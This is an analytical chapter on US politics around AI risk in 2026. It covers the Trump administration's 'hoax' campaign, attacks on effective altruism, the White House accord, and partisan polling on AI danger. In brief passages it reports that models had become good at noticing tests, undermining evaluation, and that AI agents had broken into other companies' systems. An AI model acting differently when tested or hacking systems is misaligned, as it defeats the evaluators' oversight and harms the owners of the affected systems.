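One of the first replies came from All-In, a podcast hosted by Sacks and three other technology investors. Sacks had left his White House job but still advised Trump and co-chaired the president's science council. In an episode around 11 September, the hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", military slang for propaganda. They linked it to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026).

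On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models at a slower pace. He wanted every leading company to act as if the Hugging Face hack had happened to it. Elon Musk, who had taken OpenAI to court that spring, replied "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed within hours, though he later said that "pacing" did not mean stopping. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for slower development.

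Some people at the companies thought this wasn't enough. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes Dan Selsam, who works on making models more capable at OpenAI. He wrote that models were so good at noticing tests that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them". He said it broke his heart to give up the future he had worked for, but he thought people would lose everything if they reached it by growing AI systems instead of engineering them.

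Sacks addressed Amodei and Altman directly: "Go ahead and pace the frontier. You are the ones setting it." He said he would think better of them if they slowed down, but if they demanded regulation first, he would see it as "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season psyop.

Sacks was right that no law forces a company to train a model it is afraid of. But a company that slows down alone gives its lead to any rival that continues, and rivals that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. So Amodei could believe everything in his essay and still want a rule that bound every company. Under Sacks's test, he would have counted as insincere whether or not he believed what he wrote, unless he was willing to let rivals get ahead.

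Shares in chip makers and other investments that depended on new data centres plunged after Amodei's essay. On Monday 14 September Trump began posting about AI on Truth Social. "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers," he wrote, adding that only China was happy about it. He accused Democrats of stoking the panic and called himself the Hoax Buster. He said the only "guardrails" AI needed were "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

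The same day, at about 12:30 p.m. in Washington, the X account of the Pentagon's chief technology officer posted a photograph of Trump with a raised fist and the caption "Americanism, not effective altruism". The officer, Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic over its contract, then told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian".

Between the image and the clip of Michael's interview, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Huang was giving a live interview in Los Angeles at the All-In Summit, the podcast's conference, and put Trump on speakerphone. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told the audience. "The whole thing is a hoax." He said opposition to AI served people who did not want America to succeed, possibly "political people" and possibly China. Huang replied, "We're not going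 to let that happen, sir" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*).

Huang was less dismissive when he was not talking to the president. At the same event he said that people should take whistleblowers' warnings seriously, praised Coxon for his "great courage", and said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt "out of control". But he rejected predictions that AI could end the world, which he called "not grounded in science" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). A week earlier he had suggested that alarm about AI and cybersecurity helped the security industry sell its products. Nvidia has an even larger interest in playing down alarm, since a slowdown in AI would hurt its chip sales.

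Futrelle thought Trump was reacting to the stock market, because spending on AI was propping up a weak economy. The fall in share prices may explain why he posted on that Monday, but it can't explain his opinion, since he had already dismissed the risk of extinction. His government had been less sure in May, when Anthropic's Mythos model worried White House officials enough that they considered reviewing the most advanced models before release. Trump weakened a plan for 90-day reviews after Sacks and industry leaders objected that this was far too long.

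### A hoax, a creed and a foreign beneficiary

Trump added fear of AI to a list of things he had already told his supporters not to believe, including the Russia investigation, climate change, his impeachments and something he called "Transgender for Everyone". Supporters who accepted the list could dismiss the fear without hearing anything about how engineers train AI systems. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto had used a similar list, but he was writing for investors, and his enemies were ideas such as "sustainability" and "tech ethics". Trump's list consisted mostly of attacks on him, so it cast anyone who kept worrying about AI as siding with the people who had impeached him.

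"Hoax" is also a much stronger charge than "mistake", because it implies that someone knows the truth and is hiding it. It is hard to identify such a person in September. Coxon had given up his job, and Amodei was talking down the industry's prospects while preparing to sell shares in his own company. Trump asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their businesses. It is plausible that they are worried, or that they expect the rules to hurt their rivals more. Trump preferred an explanation like the second, but his question doesn't rule out the first.

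The Pentagon's image blamed effective altruism, a movement few Americans had heard of. As Leicht had noticed a year earlier, no important Republican would take offence at attacks on it. The movement was also easy to caricature. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, about 69% were men and 75% were white, with an average age of 32. But blaming effective altruists did not fit that week's events very well, because Musk and Altman had also called for slower development, and in November 2023 Altman's allies had blamed effective altruists for his firing.

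Attacking an obscure movement has a drawback, because reporters then have to explain it. *Axios* ran its explainer the day after the image appeared. Scribner (2026) wrote in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the movement had taken up malaria prevention before AI safety. Forlini asked whether the administration was giving the movement its biggest platform ever, and wrote that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. Her evidence was a poll that Politico published two days after Trump's posts, too soon to show that the posts had any effect.

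The claim that China would gain from a slowdown did not address whether the danger was real, and it assumed that only America would slow down. Julian Gewirtz argued in the newsletter Transformer that week that the United States would have to regulate AI at home before it could persuade China to cooperate. Trump was about to hold a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, with Altman and Huang among the guests, so a joint limit could at least have come up.

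### An official meme

Trump's government had been making memes since 2025. The Washington Post's *Inside the Trump White House’s relentless strategy to dominate news* (2025) reported that the White House digital team had posted a picture of chained men boarding a deportation flight, and a portrait of Trump in a golden crown captioned "LONG LIVE THE KING". The team wanted the posts to stand out on a crowded internet and please voters who, officials believed, wanted aggressive action. Trump also made some memes himself using AI. PBS News' *With AI memes, Trump promotes mythical version of himself* (2026) appeared five days before the Pentagon's image.

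*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026), published in Semafor, reported that an organised effort had made effective altruists the enemy. The campaign's joke was weaker than the best of e/acc's, which were funny to people who knew the subject. It differed from them mainly because the administration was telling it.

| | An anonymous e/acc account | The Pentagon's account |
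|---|---|---|
| Reach | Depends on whether people find the post funny enough to share | Reporters cover it as news, so it reaches people who never use X |
| Authority | None beyond the joke | The office behind it helps decide which AI companies the military uses |
| Deniability | The author can call it a "shitpost" or delete the account | The department is responsible, and lawyers can quote it |

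The image mattered mainly because it had the government's authority behind it. An AI company could ignore Guillaume Verdon when he called effective altruism a "death cult". But by the time the image appeared, the Pentagon had been trying for months to stop its contractors from dealing with Anthropic, so a company that wanted military work could reasonably read the caption as advice about whom to hire and what its executives should say in public.

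The official post was also unlikely to help the government in an appeal. It was a joke about a philosophy that officials associated with Anthropic, and less than three weeks earlier Judge Rita Lin had ruled that the government illegally retaliated against the company for its opinions. The appeals court in Washington nevertheless upheld the narrower designation eleven days after the image appeared.

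Some attacks on "doomers" had official or corporate backing but were as deniable as posts from an anonymous account. In November, Model Republic's investigation *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to promote articles favourable to the AI industry. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers", and others defended selling advanced chips to China. Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor, but one was labelled an advertisement and named Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future.

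The Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies' conduct, published this investigation and qualifies its findings with "probably." If it is right, the same marketing network helped to argue both that warnings about AI were harmful and that China should be able to buy American chips. That would fit poorly with Trump's claim that the warnings helped China.

The New Republic's *Hegseth Builds Secret MAGA Influencer Army* relayed a Washington Post report that the Pentagon had given civilian jobs to conservative veterans with large followings, who promoted Hegseth's favourite causes and attacked the administration's critics. One of them, the retired colonel Rob Maness, had more than 135,000 followers on X. Readers cannot easily tell whether a private citizen or a government employee wrote such posts. The report does not connect these veterans with the campaign against effective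 altruism.

### "Shrimp over families"

In the week of 21 September, a memo about effective altruism circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) attributes it to a Trump political adviser who does not work there. The adviser accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and "possible machine minds over Americans".

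Each phrase distorts something that some effective altruists believe:

- Foreigners: they think that a child's nationality does not affect how much the child's life matters, and that money saves more lives in poor countries.
- Shrimp: some want to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp, because farms raise them in huge numbers and cheap changes might help.
- Hypothetical people: longtermists care about future generations.
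- Machine minds: some want to find out whether AI systems could have interests that deserve protection.

These beliefs concern where the next donation would do the most good, and none of them implies that a family should suffer for the sake of a shrimp. They also have little to do with whether AI could escape human control, which would endanger living Americans before anyone else. The complaint about machine minds would apply better to e/acc's founders, who looked forward to intelligence moving out of human bodies. Andreessen, who put two of those founders on his list of patron saints, sits on Trump's science council.

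The memo's author placed Amodei among the people who built the movement and described his family's links to it as "The Anthropic knot". His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky. Curi and Caputo noted that the memo also raised abortion and veganism, without tying either to Amodei, and mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried. Anthropic had been trying to distance itself from the movement. Amodei has said he is not an effective altruist, and Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term. The memo had some basis on this point, however, because early Anthropic employees and funders did have close ties to the movement.

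Some of the hostility was more personal. Months earlier, when Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting with Trump, White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president, one official told Axios. People close to the administration thought Anthropic employed too many Biden-era liberals and strange Californians. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company was just as hostile, calling effective altruists' beliefs crazy and dangerous.

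Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay about a drowning child helped inspire the movement, replied on 20 October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). He argued that anyone who would ruin their shoes to save a child from a pond should also pay for mosquito nets. He thought it natural that an administration that had cut foreign aid would dislike people who gave away their own money. He defends the movement's charitable work well, but several of his supporting claims need qualifying.

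| Singer's claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| A White House memo described effective altruism as "putting shrimp over families" | Close. The phrase Axios quoted was "shrimp over families", and the author was an outside adviser |
| Donors have directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives | GiveWell, the charity evaluator, made this estimate of its own work. Not all its donors belong to the movement |
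| Trump's approval is −26%, while the movement has majority support among people familiar with its ideas | The first figure must be net approval among the public. The second covers only people who know the movement, so the two are not comparable |
| "Misaligned" means that an AI tends to want to destroy humanity | Wrong. A misaligned system has aims that differ from its makers' aims, and it could do harm without wanting to destroy anyone |

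Singer also credited effective altruists with inspiring AI companies' leaders to call for slower development, praise that Sacks could have quoted as a confession. The claim goes further than the evidence supports, since hacks by AI agents had given executives a separate reason to worry.

### Villains on both sides

Right-wing outlets mostly took up the administration's account. Breitbart had attacked effective altruism months before Trump did. In May, its columnist John Nolte called the movement's "sinister globalist goal" the real existential risk of AI. On 15 September, Fox News published *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026). It described Moskovitz as a Democratic megadonor and reported that Coefficient Giving was considering a $1 billion push on AI, amid accusations that its network had coordinated a "doomerism"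 campaign. Earlier reporting had shown that the funding was real, but Coxon's resignation and Musk's three-word reply to Amodei are hard to attribute to Moskovitz.

The left did not defend the people Trump was attacking. In the same week, Émile Torres, who had helped to coin the term TESCREAL, published *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026). Torres called effective altruism a dangerous cult and feared that Anthropic's stock-market listing would bring the movement billions of dollars. In The Nation, Futrelle ridiculed Trump's conspiracy theory and the idea of "far-left" Silicon Valley billionaires, but also argued that effective altruism's excesses were much worse than doomerism.

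The New Republic also attacked both the administration and the movement. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) joked that the administration had always been hostile to both effectiveness and altruism, but called effective altruism an excuse for Silicon Valley's elite to hoard wealth. The article opens with the collapse of FTX and says the Pentagon started the feud with a "seemingly unprompted" post, but the post followed a week of warnings, and Hegseth had mocked the movement in February.

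Four years after FTX went bankrupt, its founder appeared in almost every account of effective altruism, including the Axios explainer and the White House memo. Jacobin illustrated its own attack with a photograph of Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty over the FTX fraud. Manifund, a fundraising body linked to the movement, had recently hired her as an administrator despite an uproar. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis complained that a movement founded to help distant strangers increasingly gave its money to its own members. This coverage offered some evidence about the movement's judgement but none about AI.

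Some of the coverage was favorable. Singer's essay includes a picture of an Economist cover that he says called effective altruism "this century's biggest idea". If so, the magazine was praising the movement while the Pentagon was portraying it as something that didn't belong.

Many effective altruists kept quiet. This was understandable, since someone who donates to buy mosquito nets has little to gain from arguing with the Pentagon, but their silence made the caricature of the movement easier to believe. Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who had joined the movement in 2017, complained in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that people were judging it by its "loudest minority". Olvera wrote that many members, including some who worked on AI safety, did not think AI would kill everyone.

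### From the hoax to the accord

On 19 September Trump promised that his government would not "in any way hinder or stifle" the AI industry. In the same announcement he said he would create an "AI Force", led by a new AI czar. Chamath Palihapitiya, another host of All-In, was among the people mentioned for the job.

On the eve of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Gold (2026), in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, expected technology executives visiting Washington to be celebrated rather than reprimanded. Trump and several of their companies signed the accord, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. In an executive order the same day, Trump told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", without changing its legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The word had previously meant a hypothetical system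 far more capable than people, as distinct from existing AI. Under the new usage, a campaigner who wants to ban superintelligence appears to want to ban all AI, including chatbots and spam filters.

Trump announced the renamed "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its leader, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). An intelligence director is an unlikely choice to manage something the president regards as a pure hoax, though Clayton's appointment was not a victory for the safety camp.

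In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two months earlier he had put the word in scare quotes and presented himself as the only guardrail needed. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

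These statements conflict less than they seem to. Sacks had told companies to restrain themselves and stop asking the government to do it, which is roughly what a voluntary accord lets them do. Amodei had wanted a slower pace and federal legislation. The accord gave him neither, but it did set deadlines for some promises. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that by early December Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due a month later.

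SB 1047 would also have required outside audits, but California could have enforced them in court. The federal version relies on the companies keeping their word and wanting to stay in the president's favour. Still, Anthropic was a party to it ten weeks after Trump's allies began presenting Amodei as the face of "doomerism".

### Camps that would not hold still

In September, people close to the administration disagreed about the danger. JD Vance told All-In that anyone "building Frankenstein" should look inward and stop instead of asking for regulation. This was harsher on AI companies than anything Amodei had proposed, though Vance offered no way to make them comply.

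| | Is catastrophe a real danger? | Who should act? |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Yes | All the leading companies, with help from federal law |
| Dan Selsam | Yes | The companies, by doing more than slowing down |
| Donald Trump, on 14 September | No, it is a hoax | Nobody |
| David Sacks | The companies should judge | Any company that is frightened |
| JD Vance | Perhaps | Anyone who is building a monster |
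| Jensen Huang | No, if it means the end of the world | Any company that feels out of control |

These people fall into different groups on the first question than on the second. Sacks, Vance and Huang all wanted companies to look after themselves. Sacks allowed that their fear might be justified, while Trump's use of the word "hoax" ruled that out.

Republican candidates were less willing to dismiss the danger. Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, said "we must slow down development of AI", and Senator Susan Collins of Maine wanted to balance its promise against its risks. In Colorado a political committee that Trump had helped to fund attacked a Democrat for supporting data centres. Hashim and colleagues concluded that Trump's position would hurt him politically. They may be right, but Rogers and Collins both lost in November despite departing from his position, and AI ranked 22nd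 among the issues voters cared about.

Basu reported that people inside AI companies feared warnings about catastrophe would become "coded as anti-Trump politics". The fear was reasonable in mid-September, when a Republican who repeated Amodei's warning was contradicting the president by name. It looked less accurate after Trump signed an accord with the companies and accepted the word "guardrails". The association could still outlast the change of policy, because people who had heard in September that effective altruists were un-American did not hear a correction the next month.

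The clearest break in the pattern came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center had also organised the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed. It criticised Anthropic for warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promises to pause development unilaterally. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists and included Max Tegmark, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

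In the statement, a group that shared some donors and friends with Anthropic told investors not to trust the company, alongside people who had spent years mocking such groups. Two months earlier, a reader of Fox News or the White House memo would have thought Anthropic and the AI safety movement were one organisation. Liron Shapira and people close to Yudkowsky had been saying for years, mostly to each other, that they were not.

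The signatories could sign for different reasons. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone can object that Anthropic is helping to build it. An accelerationist who thinks the danger is a fantasy can object that Anthropic frightens the public about AI and then sells it. Both can call the company hypocritical, so it is impossible to tell from a signature alone whether the signatory wants AI development to stop or to go faster.

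## What surveys show about the public, 2021–2026

The fights over Anthropic, effective altruism and SB 1047 took place mostly among executives, officials and commentators. If they had also divided the public, party affiliation should have become a better predictor of fear of AI. Until 2025 it was a poor predictor, and Republicans were often more worried than Democrats. Democrats became the more worried party in 2026, and most of that change seems to have come before Trump called the danger a hoax.

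### When party made little difference

Pew Research Center has asked several times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited. By 2025 the shares were nearly equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. Someone annoyed by chatbots and someone afraid of extinction could give the same answer, so these figures measure general unease.

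On 3 April 2023, five days after Yudkowsky's essay appeared in Time, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 46% in all. When YouGov repeated the question on 20 November, during the crisis at OpenAI, the total was 43% of 1,989 adults. Public concern had not risen between the two polls, although the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the statement on extinction in that time. The three-point fall could be sampling error.

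Conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals that year, by 45% to 42%. Accelerationists were mocking "doomers" at the time and Andreessen was publishing his list of enemies, but polls did not yet show that the quarrel had reached the public.

Two years later, caution was still popular in both parties. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters preferred to develop AI carefully, and two in ten preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). Majorities of Republicans and conservatives chose caution, though Democrats and liberals were more likely to do so.

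### Trust changed sides

The clearest early reversals were in whom people trusted. Pew and a team led by Rutgers University researchers each asked the same questions before and after Trump returned to office.

| | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | 70% | 54% | 61% | 74% |
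| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew) | 60% | 59% | 53% | 65% |
| Confidence in AI to act in the public interest (Rutgers) | 45% | 56% | 56% | 44% |

The Pew Research Center figures come from *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The second round of interviews took place on 17–23 February 2026. The change in views of the government may have little to do with AI. People tend to trust a government run by their own party, and Biden was president during the first round and Trump during the second.

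That explanation works less well for companies. Overall distrust of them stayed at 59% because the parties moved in opposite directions. Many technology executives had courted Trump by then, and his officials were championing the industry, so Democrats may have begun to see AI companies as part of his coalition.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that overall confidence in AI also barely changed, at 46%, but the more confident party became the less confident one. Rutgers interviewed 4,767 people in late 2024 and 5,154 between 5 July and 1 August 2026. The participants were online volunteers matched to the population by age, race, region and other traits. This method is less reliable than random sampling, but Pew found a similar reversal.

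Ratings of several individual companies show the same pattern. In May 2026 Axios published its yearly reputation poll with the Harris polling company. OpenAI's score had been one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X had also widened. John Gerzema, Harris's chief executive, said that "cultural fault lines" were forming over whether AI was a benefactor or a "broligarchy".

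Anthropic's partisan gap was only one point, although two of the most powerful men in the government had attacked the company by name, including Trump less than three months earlier. Republicans may not have heard about its dispute with the Pentagon, or may not have cared. Anthropic also ranked 15th of the 100 companies, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

Republicans became less trusting on at least one measure. Gallup (2026) found that the share who trusted businesses' use of AI fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest decline of any political group, though Republicans were still the most likely to trust it. Although the parties had changed their minds about whom to trust, they still wanted similar regulation. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI.

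### Liberals and the end of humanity

By 15 September 2026, YouGov had published new answers to its question about AI ending the human race, under the headline *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%.

Subtracting the conservative figure from the liberal one gives the gap in each year:

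2023: 42 − 45 = −3 points

2026: 61 − 44 = +17 points

The gap therefore swung by 20 points, 19 of which came from the change among liberals. The one-point change among conservatives is too small to distinguish from no change. About as many conservatives were worried as when ChatGPT was new, so any attempts to ridicule them out of this fear over those three years had little visible effect.

But the flat conservative figure could hide a real effect. AI became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, and its agents had begun to break into other companies' systems. If these events frightened liberals, they should have frightened some conservatives too. Perhaps they did, but distrust of "doomers" or confidence in Trump reassured others and kept the total flat. These attitudes could have had that effect just by preventing new worry, without changing the minds of conservatives who were already worried.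 Two polls three years apart cannot settle this, and YouGov would have to ask the same people repeatedly to find out.

Liberals could have moved for several reasons too. They may have been responding to the same advances, or to more frequent warnings, since Hoes and Gilardi had found that headlines about catastrophe make people more concerned about it. They may also have come to dislike AI because Trump and his donors embraced it. Only the last reason would count as sorting by group identity.

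Trump's "hoax" posts probably did not open the gap, because he began posting on 14 September and YouGov's article was online the next day. Some of the interviews may have come after the first posts, since YouGov can finish a survey in a day, as it did with more than 20,000 people in April 2023. But it would be extraordinary for 19% of liberals to become worried overnight.

An earlier poll also suggests that Democrats were already more fearful than Republicans six months before the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said they were. People may have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so the answers are not directly comparable with those about AI.

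### After the "hoax" posts

Public First, a London polling company (not the American campaign network of the same name), conducted the first major poll of the campaign as the campaign was starting. It interviewed 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Politico described the combined 63% as people who saw a real possibility of destruction.

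Seventy per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate danger from AI, as did 60% of Trump voters. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the same share of each group thought destruction almost certain. Trump was calling the danger a hoax that week, though some of his voters answered the survey before he posted this.

The public was also less suspicious of the warnings than David Sacks was. About half of people thought AI leaders were sincere when they talked about extinction, while 26% thought they did it to make their products seem powerful.

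*Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 15 and 16 September, when the posts were in the news, offers the best view of how Republicans received the president's message. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. Asked whether they prioritized safety or innovation, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats chose safety.

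A few days later the parties looked further apart. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans surveyed on 18–21 September called the risks of AI "very serious", a 24-point gap between the parties. Trump's posts may not explain the wider gap, because the question differs from the earlier ones and "very serious" picks out only the most worried people.

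The partisan gap in worry about AI depends on how much worry a survey counts. In a survey published in July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84.2% of Republicans and 85.2% of Democrats thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. Democrats are more likely to be very worried, though, so a survey that counts only strong worry can find a larger gap.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"). It also found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Even if all the opponents belonged to the same party, they would be a minority of it.

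When asked which concerned them more, 52% of the same respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. In addition, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, the industry that was issuing the warnings. This combination is awkward for both camps in Washington, because the public shared Dario Amodei's fear and wanted the rules he asked for, but mostly did not trust AI executives like him.

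### Control, speed and China

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the most careful of the autumn polls, interviewing 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 24 and 28 September. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most Republicans and most Democrats agreed on both.

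Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about the speed of AI development. Among all respondents, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with only about half of Republicans. According to AP-NORC (2026), the margins of error were 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans. That gives a margin of about 6.4 points for the difference between the parties, so sampling error does not explain a gap of about 25 points.

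Earlier polls had found a much smaller gap between Democrats and Republicans. In a poll for The Economist in late spring, YouGov (2026) asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, and 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said yes. YouGov asked the question again in July.

| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Democrats who said too fast | Republicans who said too fast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May–1 June | YouGov | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
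| 25–27 July | YouGov | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 points |

On this question, unlike on extinction, Republicans seem to have moved more than Democrats. Part of the Republican decline had happened by July, before the hoax posts. The September figures are harder to interpret because almost nobody is undecided in AP-NORC's results, while 11% of people in YouGov's July poll chose none of the three speeds. If undecided Republicans tend to pick "about right" when they have to choose, some of the extra gap comes from the form of the question. Trump's campaign may account for some of the rest, but measuring how much would require a poll with identical wording just before and just after it.

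The overall share of Americans who said AI was advancing too quickly hardly changed during the year, even as Republicans and Democrats moved apart. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63% in February, and the figure was 65%, 63% and 64% in later polls.

People are more divided over competing with China than over the danger of AI. Slightly fewer than half of the people AP-NORC interviewed thought competing with China on AI was highly important, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think so. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Trump's voters in the Politico poll were also especially likely to want America to keep its lead. The public as a whole was split on whether slowing down to reduce the risk was acceptable if America might fall behind.

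When Politico asked about pausing AI development, 58% of Harris voters wanted a pause and 28% wanted companies to continue. Trump voters were more evenly divided, at 44% to 40%. Since 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, at least 16% must have seen that risk without backing a pause. The same was true of at least 12% of Harris voters. These voters may accept that the danger is real but think that a Chinese lead would be worse, or that a pause wouldn't work. This suggests that Trump's argument about China had a more receptive audience than his argument about a conspiracy.

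More people want to slow AI development than stop it altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) used that contrast as its headline. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% of adults preferred slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Amodei's call for a slower pace was closer to public opinion than Yudkowsky's indefinite ban or the accelerationists' push to build AI faster.

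Democrats and Republicans differ widely on how much the government should regulate AI, but the gap has not been growing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 people between 17 February and 20 March 2026 whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Between 16 June and 19 July it asked 1,320 people, 1,241 of whom had answered the first time. According to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share answering "too little" rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. If anything, the parties moved slightly closer on regulation while their views on speed seemed to be separating.

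Opposition to new data centres is the only attitude in the Annenberg survey that clearly changed. It rose from 49% to 61% overall, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Republicans moved at least as far as Democrats, even though their president was promoting data centres. A data centre affects local electricity bills, which people can judge without being told what their side thinks.

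Neither party has made the subject its own. Polls even disagree about which has the advantage:

- In April, 51% of registered voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% thought Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error, according to Fox News (2026).
- In mid-September a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge, as reported by Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*.
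- A week later Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* announced a significant Democratic advantage.

AP-NORC's results may explain the confusion. About four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Even among people who identified with a party, only about half thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. When so many people have no preference, small differences in a poll's sample or wording can decide which party comes out ahead.

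### How firm these opinions are

Polls on extinction produce very different numbers depending on what they ask.

| What people agreed to | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac, September 2026 |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | Politico, September 2026 |
| The risk is significant or destruction is almost certain | 37% | Politico, September 2026 |
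| Extinction from AI is likely | About a quarter | The Argument, May–June 2026 |
| AI is one of the two most important issues | 6% | The Argument, May–June 2026 |

The words "concerned" and "potentially" make the question easy to agree with. A parent can be very concerned about a child's death while thinking it extremely unlikely, so an answer about concern mixes how bad an outcome would be with how probable it is. Extinction is about as bad as an outcome can be, and some people may feel it would be strange to say they are "not concerned" about it. The word "moderate" in Politico's scale is also vague, since one person may mean 2% by it and another 40%.

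Another YouGov survey asked about nine possible causes of human extinction. Forty-four per cent of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons, 67% for a world war, 62% for an act of God and 25% for an alien invasion. Some people seem willing to call almost any catastrophe likely when a pollster names it, so a high figure for AI alone may not mean that respondents have thought much about AI.

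Wording also affects how people answer questions about policy, as the rival polls on SB 1047 showed. An actual law has costs, exceptions and opponents who can pay for advertising, but a question about "safety standards" or "guardrails" leaves most of that out.

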